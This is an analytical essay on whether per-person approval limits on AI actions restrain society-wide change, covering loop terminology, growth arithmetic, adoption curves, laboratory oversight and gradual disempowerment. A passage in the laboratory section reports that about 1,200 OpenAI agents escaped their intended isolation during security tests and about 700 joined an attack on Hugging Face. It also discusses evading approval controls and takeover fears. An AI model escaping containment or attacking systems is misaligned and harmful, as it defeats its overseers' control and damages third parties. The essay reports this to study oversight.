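# Limits on each person's pace with AI and the total rate of change across society

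## The proposal to hold AI to the pace at which people approve its actions

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write computer code, answer customers' letters and run errands on the web much faster than people can. Some proposals for keeping these systems safe let them produce any number of drafts, plans or suggestions, but require a person to approve each one before it takes effect. Since people read and decide slowly, the effects should arrive slowly too, which leaves time to find mistakes. It is harder to say whether this also holds for a whole society in which a great many people use the same few systems.

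### Language models, chatbots and agents

Most of these systems are built on a language model, a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next in a passage. Developers train it by adjusting a very large set of numbers inside the program until its predictions fit an enormous body of existing writing. The pieces of text are called tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and the program writes by adding one token after another. Running a trained model to produce output for a user is called inference, and every answer requires some, which takes time on a computer chip.

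A chatbot is a language model that answers a user's typed questions with text, and it affects the world only through what the user does with that text. An agent is a language model that can also use tools. Software around the model, which Zhu and Cai (2026) call the harness in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, runs a cycle. The model proposes a step, the harness carries it out (a web search, a change to a file, a payment), the result goes back into the model as text, and the model proposes another step. The harness also controls what the model is permitted to do. Zhu and Cai stress that ability and authority vary separately, so a model that reasons well may have no power to act, while a weak one may hold wide credentials. They describe authority as ranging from only making recommendations, to taking reversible actions with approval, to acting directly.

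An operator is a person who directs an AI system and approves what it does. An approval is a single decision by an operator that lets an AI output or action take effect, such as pasting a chatbot's paragraph into a letter and posting it, or clicking "allow" when an agent requests permission to delete a file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In those terms, an approval is the decision, which comes after the software's recommendation and before its execution.

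### In, on and over the loop

Engineers describe a person's position in relation to "the loop", the repeating cycle of proposal, action and result. The clearest definitions come from work on weapons. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sorts systems by what the machine does while the person is thinking. When a person is in the loop, the machine performs a task, then waits for approval before continuing. When a person is on the loop, the machine keeps going unless the person halts it. When a person is out of the loop, they cannot observe the machine or intervene in time, as with a thermostat in an empty house, where the owner finds out whether the heating worked after coming home.

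Writers on AI also use a looser label, "over the loop", for a person who sets the aims beforehand and reviews the results afterwards. Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A manager in the loop clicks to release each refund. A manager on the loop watches refunds go out on a screen and can stop them. A manager over the loop writes the refund policy on Monday, caps the amounts, and reads a summary on Friday. She is out of the loop for every refund by Scharre's test of timing, although she can change the policy for the following week.

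Public discussion blurs these positions. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, found that technology companies use "human in the loop" for at least three arrangements: a person who gives the software its instructions, a person who takes over at key moments, and a person who checks the finished work. In an OpenAI demonstration, an agent made dinner reservations, called a car and bought concert tickets, and returned control to the user for logins and payment details. All of this counts as having a human in the loop in the ordinary, loose sense. The argument from human pace needs Scharre's strict sense, because the software waits for the person only in that sense, while a person on the loop has to keep up with a machine that sets its own speed.

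### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the safety case goes as follows.

1. An AI system affects the world only through a person. Its proposals do nothing until the person approves them.
2. Approval takes time, because the person has to read the proposal, understand it and decide.
3. The AI's work therefore takes effect at a human rate, however fast the software turns out proposals.
4. Mistakes take time to show. When change comes slowly, people see the results of early steps before many later ones have followed.
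5. People therefore keep the ability to notice errors and correct them.

If one approval takes *t* seconds and an operator works for *T* seconds, she can give at most *T/t* approvals. An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds, which allows 480 approvals at a minute each or 5,760 at five seconds each. A ceiling on how many approvals one operator can give in a period is a per-person limit, whether it comes from human working speed or from a rule.

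In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a rule of this kind for weapons. The US Congress would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and time-critical defence would be exempt, so the rule would not apply in some of the fastest-moving situations. Five seconds is also little time to think. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* cites a century of psychological research for the claim that people who take less than a minute tend to overlook contradictory information and suppress doubt. A five-second minimum could therefore give a person enough time to approve the use of force but too little to find a reason against it.

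The claim that slowness protects people has its best worked-out version in Scharre's account of what he calls damage potential. This is the harm a system could do after it begins to fail and before a person can correct it, and it depends on how hazardous the task is and on how long the correction takes. Scharre gives no formula, but in the simplest case the harm is a product:

harm per action × actions per minute × minutes until someone steps in

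If an agent sends 100 mistaken letters a minute and its operator takes ten minutes to notice, 1,000 go out before she does. When the agent has to wait for approval of each letter, an operator who catches the first mistake can stop the rest. Scharre calls the need to authorise each engagement a "natural fail-safe". It works only if the operator recognises the mistake when she sees it, so it doesn't stop an error that looks right on the screen and turns out wrong a month later.

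Slow human reactions can be dangerous when a machine does not wait for people. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned of this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A driver who reacts late, he pointed out, may already have hit the wall. He also imagined a program that runs a bottle factory for maximum output. The factory's owner could go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Even if people can in principle criticise what a machine does, Wiener argued, they may do so too late for the criticism to matter. He wanted human understanding of machines to develop in step with their performance. Requiring approval serves a similar end by holding the machine back until the person has caught up.

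### Who argues for it, and on what grounds

People wanted to remain the agents in computer-assisted work long before chatbots existed. In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a programme for "augmenting human intellect", and people who prefer this approach to autonomous software still speak of intelligence augmentation. Augmentation in Engelbart's sense keeps the person in charge but also raises the pace, because he wanted people to solve harder problems and solve them sooner.

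"Tool AI" is a later idea with safety as its main purpose. *Tool AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He used it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes his distinction between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data. The agent then executes the action, while the tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought such software safer because it has no aim of its own to pursue and so no reason to deceive its user. His argument doesn't depend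 on how long the user takes to decide.

The same holds for the best-known recent statement, *Cyborgism*, a LessWrong post by Kees and Janus (2023). They want to speed up alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, without building autonomous agents. Their "cyborg" is a person working closely with a language model that has no goals of its own, and in their words "the human is the only one steering". Their example is Loom, an interface that displays many possible continuations of a text as a branching tree. The user prunes the branches that go wrong and extends the ones she likes, so she sets the direction of the work. Kees and Janus want as much as possible to pass between person and model, so a slow human reader is an obstacle to their plan.

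They are also wary of approval as a safeguard. They suggest that a system that cannot act without its user's approval may still be an agent if its task is to do what an agent would do. And someone who has built a system that a person really steers will be constantly tempted to record the steering and automate it.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, comes closer to a rule about approvals. In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023) proposed that developers build capable systems to ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or the firing of an employee. The person would have to understand the reasons, benefits and drawbacks rather than just click "Okay", and the AI might have to teach her the background and even quiz her. One approval could take an hour. Schulman was thinking of a future in which companies run by AI decide much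 faster than companies run by people, and he wanted people to keep the important decisions. He listed the slowness among the proposal's problems and expected pressure to drop the rule "because it'll slow things down". He called the idea deeply flawed and offered it for discussion.

Mckernon and Shovelain's *Keep humans in the loop* does make an argument about society as a whole. It uses "loop" for any system that people take part in, from a supply chain to a government. The paper claims that such systems have some protection against coordination failures, outcomes that nearly everyone dislikes and nobody can escape alone, as long as the people in them have some influence. It attributes this protection to empathy and the power to refuse, as when workers object to harmful orders, managers listen, and customers complain. The paper supports this with examples but no measurements, and one of its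 own examples is a reason not to rely on the protection too much. Countries undercut each other's business taxes until all of them collect less than they want, even though people work at every level of their governments.

None of these writers makes the whole argument. Scharre describes how approval can stop a failure early, but only for a weapon and its operator. Wiener describes the gap between fast machines and slow understanding. Schulman expects required approval to slow things down, and he considers that a drawback. The claim that slow approval by each person will keep a society's rate of change slow enough to correct is reconstructed from parts like these, and it should not rest on any one writer's authority.

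### From one operator to a society

Opponents of the proposal argue that keeping a person in the loop slows the work too much for the practice to last. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* bases this argument on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step of a process keeps its old speed, that step limits the gain from speeding up the others. Where a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, the process can never run more than 1/*h* times as fast as before. In the essay's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-speed share-trading program, so better software can at most double the program's speed. Rivals without an overseer face no such limit, so a firm that wants to survive has a motive to remove the person, or to keep her but let her approve actions without reading them. The essay adds that users check a tool's answers less as they come to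 trust it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the model of control itself, in which a person approves every action.

Amdahl's law limits how fast a single process can run as long as one person must actually review and approve the AI's actions, which may appeal to someone who wants AI to move at human speed. But a society runs a vast number of these processes in parallel, and each new operator can approve more actions, so the law does not cap the total.

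Defense One (2015) proposed a different kind of limit, "human circuit breakers" for autonomous systems. These were modeled on the trading halts that regulators introduced after the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A trading halt responds to price movements, whoever is buying or selling. Unlike a minimum time for each decision, it would stop a plunge caused entirely by unhurried human decisions.

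Route-finding software, Karnofsky's own example of a safe tool, shows how requiring people to approve each action can fail to limit the total change across society. Each driver sees the suggested route and chooses to follow it, so the software never acts without a person's approval, and decisions are made at a human pace. But so many drivers follow the suggestions that traffic patterns change. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that critics, especially in Los Angeles, accuse these apps of making traffic worse. One possible mechanism is Braess's paradox, in which adding a route makes everyone's journey longer once each driver picks the best road for himself. The essay gives no traffic measurements to support the accusation, so the harm is unproven.

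The safety case rests on the premise that a person reads and decides slowly, and its conclusion is that change will come slowly enough to correct. The premise is about one operator, but the conclusion is about the total rate, which is the amount of AI-driven change across a whole society in a given period. The argument therefore needs a further premise connecting one operator's pace to the total rate.

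## What a limit on each person does to the total

Multiplication connects one operator's pace to the total rate. Let *N* be the number of operators, *a* the number of approvals an average operator gives in a day, *s* the number of AI actions that an average approval sets going, and *e* the average effect of one action. Then:

total rate = *N* × *a* × *s* × *e*

The factor *s* is the scope of an approval. It is 1 when a shop manager clicks once for each refund and 50 when one click releases a batch of fifty. Suppose a chain of shops has ten managers who each give 40 approvals a day, and each approval releases one $30 refund. The chain pays out 10 × 40 × 1 × $30, or $12,000 a day. A limit of 20 approvals per person per day would cut that to $6,000. But the limit restricts only *a*, so the total could return to $12,000 if the chain hired ten more managers, if each click released two refunds,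 or if the average refund rose to $60.

Refunds are measured in dollars, but the effects of AI across society have no common unit, so nobody can express the total rate as a single figure. The formula still works for comparing the total rate on two dates, because the unit cancels out in the ratio.

### The same form as IPAT and the Kaya identity

Environmental scientists split up totals in the same way. The IPAT equation, which came out of a dispute around 1970 that set the biologist Barry Commoner against Paul Ehrlich and John Holdren, sets environmental impact equal to population × affluence × technology. The Kaya identity does this for carbon dioxide, setting emissions equal to population × income per head × energy used per unit of income × carbon released per unit of energy. It is true by definition because population cancels against "per head", income against "per unit of income" and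 so on, until only emissions remain on both sides. The four-factor formula for AI is also an identity, because operators cancel, then approvals, then actions.

An identity can't predict anything by itself, but it shows that a claim about the total depends on every factor. A country can emit more carbon in total even while its power stations release less per unit of energy each year, if its population and income grow faster than the power stations improve. Likewise, someone who says that a limit on *a* will hold the total down is assuming that *N*, *s* and *e* won't grow enough to offset it.

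Critics of IPAT have long objected that its factors influence one another, and the same objection applies here. An operator who may give only 20 approvals a day has a reason to make each one cover more, so a cut in *a* could push up *s*. The number of users and their activity are also linked. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, reports in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) that people on individual ChatGPT plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. Messages are not approvals, but if approvals follow a similar course, a wave of new users raises *N* at once and *a* some months later, unless a limit prevents the later rise.

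When quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

growth of total = growth of *N* + growth of *a* + growth of *s* + growth of *e*

Adding the growth rates is exact for continuously compounded rates and close enough for small yearly percentages (10% and 5% combine to 15.5% rather than 15%). A per-person limit that holds *a* constant sets one of the four terms to zero. Tightening the limit once lowers the total once, and the total then grows at the same percentage rate as before.

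### Twenty-four billion approvals a day

By late September 2026, 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT every week, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT To Be The App Store For AI*. If each of them gave 20 approvals a day, the total would be 24 billion a day. The figure of 20 is invented but modest, since at a minute each the approvals would take a person only 20 minutes a day. Spread evenly over the day, the total comes to about 278,000 approvals every second, with some 17 million people considering one at any given moment.

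Weekly users are only a rough stand-in for operators, since some people open the program once a week to ask for a recipe. Usage records give a better idea of how heavily the rest rely on it, but the growth of the count matters more here than its exact size. OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) put the number of weekly users at 500 million on 31 March 2025. Eighteen months later it was 2.4 times as large. That is growth of about 5% a month, which doubles the number in a little over 14 months. If a regulator had halved everyone's limit at the end of March 2025, from 20 approvals a day to 10, growth in users alone would have cancelled the cut in about 14 months.

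That figure assumes smooth growth, but actual growth was uneven. OpenAI reported more than 900 million at the end of March 2026, almost exactly what steady growth of 5% a month would have produced. But ChatGPT didn't pass a billion until August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, so the actual doubling took about 17 months.

"Cancelled" means that the total has returned to its level on the day of the cut. It is still half of what it would have been without the cut, and a delay of 14 or 17 months is useful to a safety case that depends on having time to notice mistakes. But the delay happens only once, and when it ends the total is as high as before and still rising. As the number of users grew, the regulator would have had to keep lowering the limit, from 20 approvals a day in March 2025 to about 8 in September 2026, to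 hold the total level.

All of this assumes that *s* and *e* stay fixed. If the scope of an approval doubled every year while the number of users kept growing at its current pace, the total would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and halving the limit would delay any given total by between six and seven months. Measuring how fast scope grows would require records of AI agents' work. Friar reports that agents at OpenAI's research organisation already put in 3.1 workdays of effort for each human workday, which would be hard if a person had to approve every step.

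A limit can also have less effect than it seems to, because it caps each person's approvals, while the total in the formula depends on the average. Suppose nine users in ten give 10 approvals a day and the tenth gives 110, so the average is 20. A limit of 50 would cut the heaviest users' approvals by more than half, but it would lower the average only to 14 and the total by 30%. A limit of 120 would change nothing.

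### Growth in users has to end

The number of users can't grow by 5% a month for ever. Economists call the spread of a technology through a population diffusion, and the usual first model of it is the logistic curve. Let *K* be the saturation level, the number of people who will ever use the technology, and let *r* be the growth rate at the very beginning, when almost nobody has it. The model then gives:

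new users per month = *r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

The curve is based on the idea that people pick up a technology from those who already use it. Adoption is slow at first, when there are few users to learn from, and near the end, when few people are left to teach. The curve is steepest when *N* is half of *K*. After that, each month brings fewer new users until the additions stop. The percentage growth rate, which is the term that goes into the sum of four, falls throughout, from *r* at the start to half of *r* at the midpoint and zero at saturation.

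World population sets the upper limit on *K*. When ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, described them as 5% of the world in a post that TipRanks (2025) quoted. That implies a population of about 8 billion. The 1.2 billion users of September 2026 are 15% of that, so *N* can grow by a factor of at most about 6.7. At 20 approvals each, 8 billion people would give 160 billion a day.

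The defenders of approval therefore have a point. As long as *s* and *e* stay fixed, the total cannot grow faster than the number of people, which has a ceiling. Software that acts without approval has no such ceiling, since a company can start another copy of an agent whenever it has the chips to run it. A lower limit on each person also lowers the ceiling on the total permanently. At 10 approvals per person per day, humanity would never give more than 80 billion a day.

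A limit on each person restrains the total more as user growth slows. Suppose the number of users follows a logistic curve that passes through 500 million in March 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026 and levels off at 8 billion. If a regulator halves the limit in September 2026, user growth cancels the cut in about 16 months. If the regulator then halves it again, growth takes about 23 months to cancel the second cut. Cancelling a third would take 9.6 billion users, more than the curve ever reaches, so that cut would hold permanently, leaving each person two or three approvals a day. On this curve, users join fastest around 2029, when their number reaches 4 billion, so the years in which a fixed limit restrains the total least are still ahead.

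Those dates depend heavily on the choice of *K*. If only 4 billion people ever use the product, the midpoint moves earlier, to late 2027. The record so far gives little help in choosing *K*. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists the weekly user counts that OpenAI has disclosed since November 2023. Up to the middle of 2026, growth was fastest between February and July 2025, when the count rose from 400 million to about 700 million, or about 60 million a month. It slowed to less than 20 million a month in the first half of 2026. A logistic curve fitted that summer would have put the midpoint at around 550 million and saturation at around 1.1 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reported that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025.

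The count then went straight past 1.1 billion. According to The Free Press Journal, Adam Fry, who leads the consumer side of ChatGPT, said it had gained about 200 million users in two months. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) still gave the figure as "more than 1.2 billion" in December. The count may have reached a new plateau, or OpenAI may just have been waiting for the next round number. *N* will certainly level off, but these counts can't show when or at what level.

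The population ceiling also holds only if a rule counts each person once. Someone with accounts at three AI companies, each of which enforces its own limit of 20, can give 60 approvals a day. Even if everyone is counted once, 8 billion people could give 160 billion approvals a day, which may be far more than a society can follow closely enough to notice and correct mistakes.

### The smallest of several ceilings

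So far the only brake on the total has been the number of approvals people can give. Other things hold it back as well. Computer chips can produce only so many tokens per second for users, a quantity that engineers call inference capacity, and every action uses some. Organisations need time to retrain staff and rearrange work before they can use what AI produces. And people may simply not want more of it. Expressed in the same unit, say actions per day, each of these is a ceiling:

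total actions ≤ the smallest of (approvals × scope, chip capacity, organisations' capacity to change, demand)

The lowest ceiling sets the total. In agriculture, this principle is called Liebig's law of the minimum. For example, a crop short of nitrogen does not grow better with more potassium.

In an invented example, approvals allow 24 billion actions a day, with each approval covering one action. The other limits are 40 billion from chips, 30 billion from demand and 6 billion from organisations, so the total is 6 billion. Halving everyone's approvals from 20 a day to 10 lowers the approval ceiling to 12 billion but leaves the total unchanged. The per-person limit reduces the total only below five approvals a day. An observer might see a strict limit alongside slow change and credit the limit, although only organisations were slowing the change.

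The rule of the smallest ceiling is a rather crude simplification for a whole society. Different ceilings bind in different places, so a limit on each person slows some places a great deal and others not at all. Suppose a software company's staff could approve 10 million actions a day, but the company can absorb only 4 million. A hospital group could absorb 9 million, but its staff can approve only 3 million. Across the two organisations, each ceiling adds up to 13 million, but together they manage only 7 million. Halving everyone's approvals leaves the software company at 4 million and cuts the hospital group to 1.5 million, so the total falls by about a fifth rather than by half.

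The binding limit can change over time. When several limits rise at different steady rates, the slowest-rising one eventually becomes the lowest. Suppose approvals are the binding limit today, at half the level of organisations' capacity to change. If the approvals limit rises with the number of users, at about 80% a year, and organisations' capacity rises by 10% a year, approvals will stop being the binding limit in about a year and a half. Halving the per-person limit would delay that by about another year and a half.

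### How to tell which ceiling binds

The most direct test is to loosen one limit and see whether total activity rises. If activity rises when a limit on approvals is loosened slightly, that limit was binding; otherwise something else was holding activity down. Economists call the gain from relaxing a constraint by one unit its shadow price, which is zero for any constraint that does not bind. A natural experiment of this kind occurred in December 2026, when OpenAI, which sells always-on agents called dots, temporarily raised the amount of use it allows each paying customer, Mediasat reported. A jump in the use of dots would mean that OpenAI's allowance had been holding its customers back. The reason for the allowance could still be scarce chips or a pricing decision, and separating the two would take a test on chip supply.

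Queues are another clue to what limits the total, because work piles up in front of whatever is slowest. If approvals are the limit, finished proposals wait for review. If chips are the limit, requests wait for an answer, or the price of an answer rises. If organisations are the limit, approved work sits unused, like code that a company accepts but doesn't release. If demand is the limit, nothing waits and people leave part of their allowances unused.

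A single product can show two of these at once. Dots run continuously and ask their users to approve sensitive actions, NDTV reported, and the user has to confirm every payment. If a dot finds something to buy at three in the morning, the purchase waits until its user wakes up, but the browsing continues all night. A limit on approvals would restrict payments long before it affected searches.

A plausible limit would barely reduce some uses of AI. ChatGPT's users create 1.5 billion images a week, according to The Free Press Journal, or about 1.25 per weekly user. A limit of 20 images a day per person would hardly change that total, unless a small minority makes most of the images.

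### Averages and sudden joint movements

Every quantity in the formula is an average over many people and a whole day, so the 278,000 approvals a second in the example is a daily mean. If each of the 1.2 billion users gave one approval in the same hour, a twentieth of the allowance, the rate in that hour would be about 333,000 a second. If they all used their full allowance in that hour, the rate would be 24 times the daily mean, without anyone breaking the limit.

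The formula also leaves out the direction of people's decisions. None of its four factors measures correlation, the degree to which the outputs or decisions of people using the same few systems move together. For example, *N*, *a* and *s* are the same whether ten thousand drivers each accept one suggested route, spread over a city and over a day, or their phones send them all down one street at eight in the morning.

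## Whether the limit is meant to stop one runaway system or a society-wide speed-up

Every phone on that crowded street is working properly, and every driver has control of the car. The jam is a different problem from an agent that sends a thousand mistaken letters before its operator notices. The safety case for approval uses the same argument for both, although they may need different remedies.

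A runaway system is one AI system, or one group of systems, that acts or improves faster than people can follow. The people in charge can hope to find it and switch it off. Society-wide acceleration is fast change that arises from many people's use of AI, with no single system out of control. Switching off AI to stop it would mean shutting down a tool that a billion people are using for purposes they approve of.

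### Why approval can work in a laboratory

Worries about runaway systems centre on the companies that train the largest models, because they now use their models to help build the next ones. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, considers the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor, which then builds a better one in turn. Anthropic expects great benefits for science and healthcare, but also a higher risk of people losing control of AI.

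If a laboratory of this kind employs 5,000 people and each may give 20 approvals a day, the ceiling is 100,000 approvals a day, compared with 24 billion in the example of ChatGPT's users. The group is also nearly fixed. The employer knows who its staff are, so nobody can get round the limit by opening a second account, and hiring another thousand people would take months and raise the ceiling by only a fifth.

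The laboratory's approvals are also few enough to audit. Reviewing one approval in a hundred, for half an hour each, would take about 63 full-time auditors. The same check on 24 billion approvals would take 15 million.

But in a laboratory, the effect of one action can be enormous, even though the numbers of operators and approvals in the four-factor formula are small and known. A flat limit of 20 treats correcting a spelling mistake in a manual the same as releasing a new model to more than a billion people, so a laboratory would do better to sort its approvals by consequence. If 50 of the day's 100,000 approvals really mattered, and three people spent an hour on each, the work would occupy about 19 of the 5,000 staff. Schulman's hour-long approval would be unworkable for a shop that handles refunds, but a laboratory could easily use it for its most serious decisions.

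Self-improvement also happens in sequence, since a model has to exist before it can help build the next one. By Amdahl's law, if human review takes a tenth of the time between models, the process can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly.

Some people doubt that AI improvement would run away. Training runs and experiments take time on scarce chips, and they limit the pace if AI cannot shorten them. The evidence so far fits a speed-up in which people still do some of the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that month that models could not yet build their successors without people, though they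 might soon.

A more serious difficulty is that approval restrains only a system that waits for it. According to OpenAI and to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart contacted one another during security tests in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July.

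The attack shows how much approval depends on security. The agents got out of an enclosure that OpenAI had built to hold them, and an approval rule is also software around a model, so a system that can get past one might get past the other. The attack doesn't show that approval fails, because nobody was approving these agents' steps one by one.

The attack also shows how much reading a strict rule would require. Three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with more than a thousand extremely long transcripts. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Anyone approving the steps in those transcripts as they happened would have had about as much to read and less time to think. Approval can work in a laboratory as long as the system can't get round it and the laboratory slows the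 agents down enough for their approvers to keep up.

### What the 2026 proposals would slow

The attack was one of two reasons Amodei gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing down the industry, including his own company. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. Both reasons concern the first danger. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly behaved as the one in July, could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. He gave no calculation to support this.

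He wanted companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up, but explicitly not to halt. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He thought that by 2026 an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

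The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published in July and signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). The newsletter writer thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare the means of slowing down but were not yet asking anyone to slow down. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further and called on the laboratories to pace development together because, they said, researchers could not reliably keep models from "going rogue" (New York State Assembly, 2026).

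All of them want to slow the arrival of more capable models. The plainest example is the "speed limit" on AI that builds AI, one of five principles for a law that Amodei set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying the purpose is "to make sure humans stay in the loop of AI development". This loop is looser than Scharre's, because people gain time to examine the new model but do not have to approve each thing it does afterwards.

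A waiting period has an advantage over a limit on each person because it caps how many generations of models a company can build in a year, however many staff it hires. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to build a new model to 30 days. With no wait, a company could build about 12 generations a year, each with the help of the last. A 14-day wait would allow about 8, a 60-day wait 4 and a 90-day wait 3. Even if building took no time, the three waits would limit the company to about 26, 6 and 4 generations. But none of them limits how much each generation improves on the last, so a few large steps could still take people by surprise.

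The Straits Times reported that Anthropic chose 14 days for itself, much less than its chief executive recommends for the law. The company also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Competition discourages longer delays. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that industry leaders were coming to agree that a slowdown might be necessary, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Other critics think delay is the wrong remedy. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, told his followers that the country must ban AI too powerful for people to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so.

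Slower progress at the laboratories would help only indirectly with a society-wide speed-up. Amodei lists economic disruption among the risks of AI and wants more time for public debate. Delaying the next model gives people longer to get used to the last one, but even if every laboratory stopped training tomorrow, the models already on sale could keep spreading to new users and new kinds of work.

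### Harm with no system out of control

Suppose a small claims court receives 1,000 claims a day and can settle 1,200. Chatbots then make claims easier to write, and the number rises to 1,500 a day. Every claim is honest, and its author has read and approved it. The court now falls behind by 300 claims a day, so after a year of 250 working days it has a backlog of 75,000, about three months' work. Limiting each person to 20 approvals a day would not reduce the backlog, because each claimant needs only one.

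Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told a much darker story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). A "multipolar" world has many powerful actors and no single dominant one. In the story, companies buy software that advises their managers, then let the software do the managing. The most automated companies close deals faster, and the others fall behind. In time the automated companies trade mostly with one another, and people can no longer tell whether the companies still serve them. Eventually this economy uses up things that people need to stay alive but machines don't.

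Critch calls the force behind the story a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends toward the same result whichever companies or machines carry it out. If one company behaves better, another takes its place, so a company that waits for a person to approve every deal would be replaced.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of the essay that the story still depends on AI systems that fail to do what people want. He argued that if each company's software served its owners, it would warn them where things were heading and help them agree to stop. But knowing about a race doesn't end it, as when governments knowingly undercut each other's business taxes. Critch's story is a thought experiment, and it gives no way to judge how likely such an outcome is.

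*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, makes the case more systematically. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, buy things and choose what to read. They also depend on people. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, so neither can ignore people for long. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens this dependence as it takes over the work, even if no AI seeks power and each replacement looks sensible by itself. Losing influence in one area can also lead to losing it in others, because those who gain wealth can use it to shape politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues fear a permanent loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

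A per-person limit does address one part of this mechanism. An office that decides 10,000 benefit claims a day needs 500 clerks if each settles 20 by hand. If AI drafts the decisions and a clerk approves one a minute, 21 clerks are enough. With a limit of 20 approvals a day, the office needs 500 again, and the state still depends on them. But that protection disappears if one approval may cover 25 claims, since 20 clerks could then do the work. The limit is also expensive, because a private company under the same rule would have to compete with rivals that employ 21 people. Kulveit and colleagues include required human oversight of critical decisions among their possible remedies, along with taxes on the revenue that AI brings in.

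People's influence may not depend so much on their work. Pensioners do little paid work but have a great deal of political weight because of their votes and savings. People might keep their influence in the same way if they own the companies that own the machines. A gradual loss should also give voters time to notice and respond. *Gradual Disempowerment* answers that votes and ownership count only while institutions respond to them, and that this responsiveness erodes. This is plausible for a state that is funded by oil and needs little from its citizens, but much less certain for an established democracy, where courts and elections have long-standing practices and people who defend them.

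### Whether a society has a maximum speed

The concern about a society-wide speed-up rests on an older idea, that a society can adapt only so fast. The economic historian Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the rate of a change often matters as much as its direction. His example was enclosure, the fencing-off of common land in England for sheep. Tudor and early Stuart governments passed laws against it but failed to stop it, and later historians thought the laws useless. Polanyi replied that the laws had slowed enclosure, which gave the people it displaced more time to find other work.

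For AI, the argument starts from how slowly institutions move. A degree takes three or four years, a parliament may sit for four or five, and a new law can take longer than either. If new systems arrive every few months, each brings new problems before anyone has dealt with the last set. The benefits don't come much sooner, because companies first have to reorganise and people have to learn new jobs. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws take time while AI moves quickly, so companies should set standards together without waiting for legislation.

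The small-claims court can handle at most 1,200 claims a day, but nobody has measured such a limit for a society, and it's doubtful that a single figure exists. Counting new releases exaggerates the burden, because a company that skips two versions of a model and adopts the third adapts only once. The capacity to adapt can also rise sharply under pressure. In the spring of 2020 many schools and courts moved online within weeks, though the speed led to lost learning and postponed trials. AI might also help the court settle claims faster. Others accept that institutions are slow but expect the same slowness to hold back the spread of AI, so that institutions roughly keep up with it.

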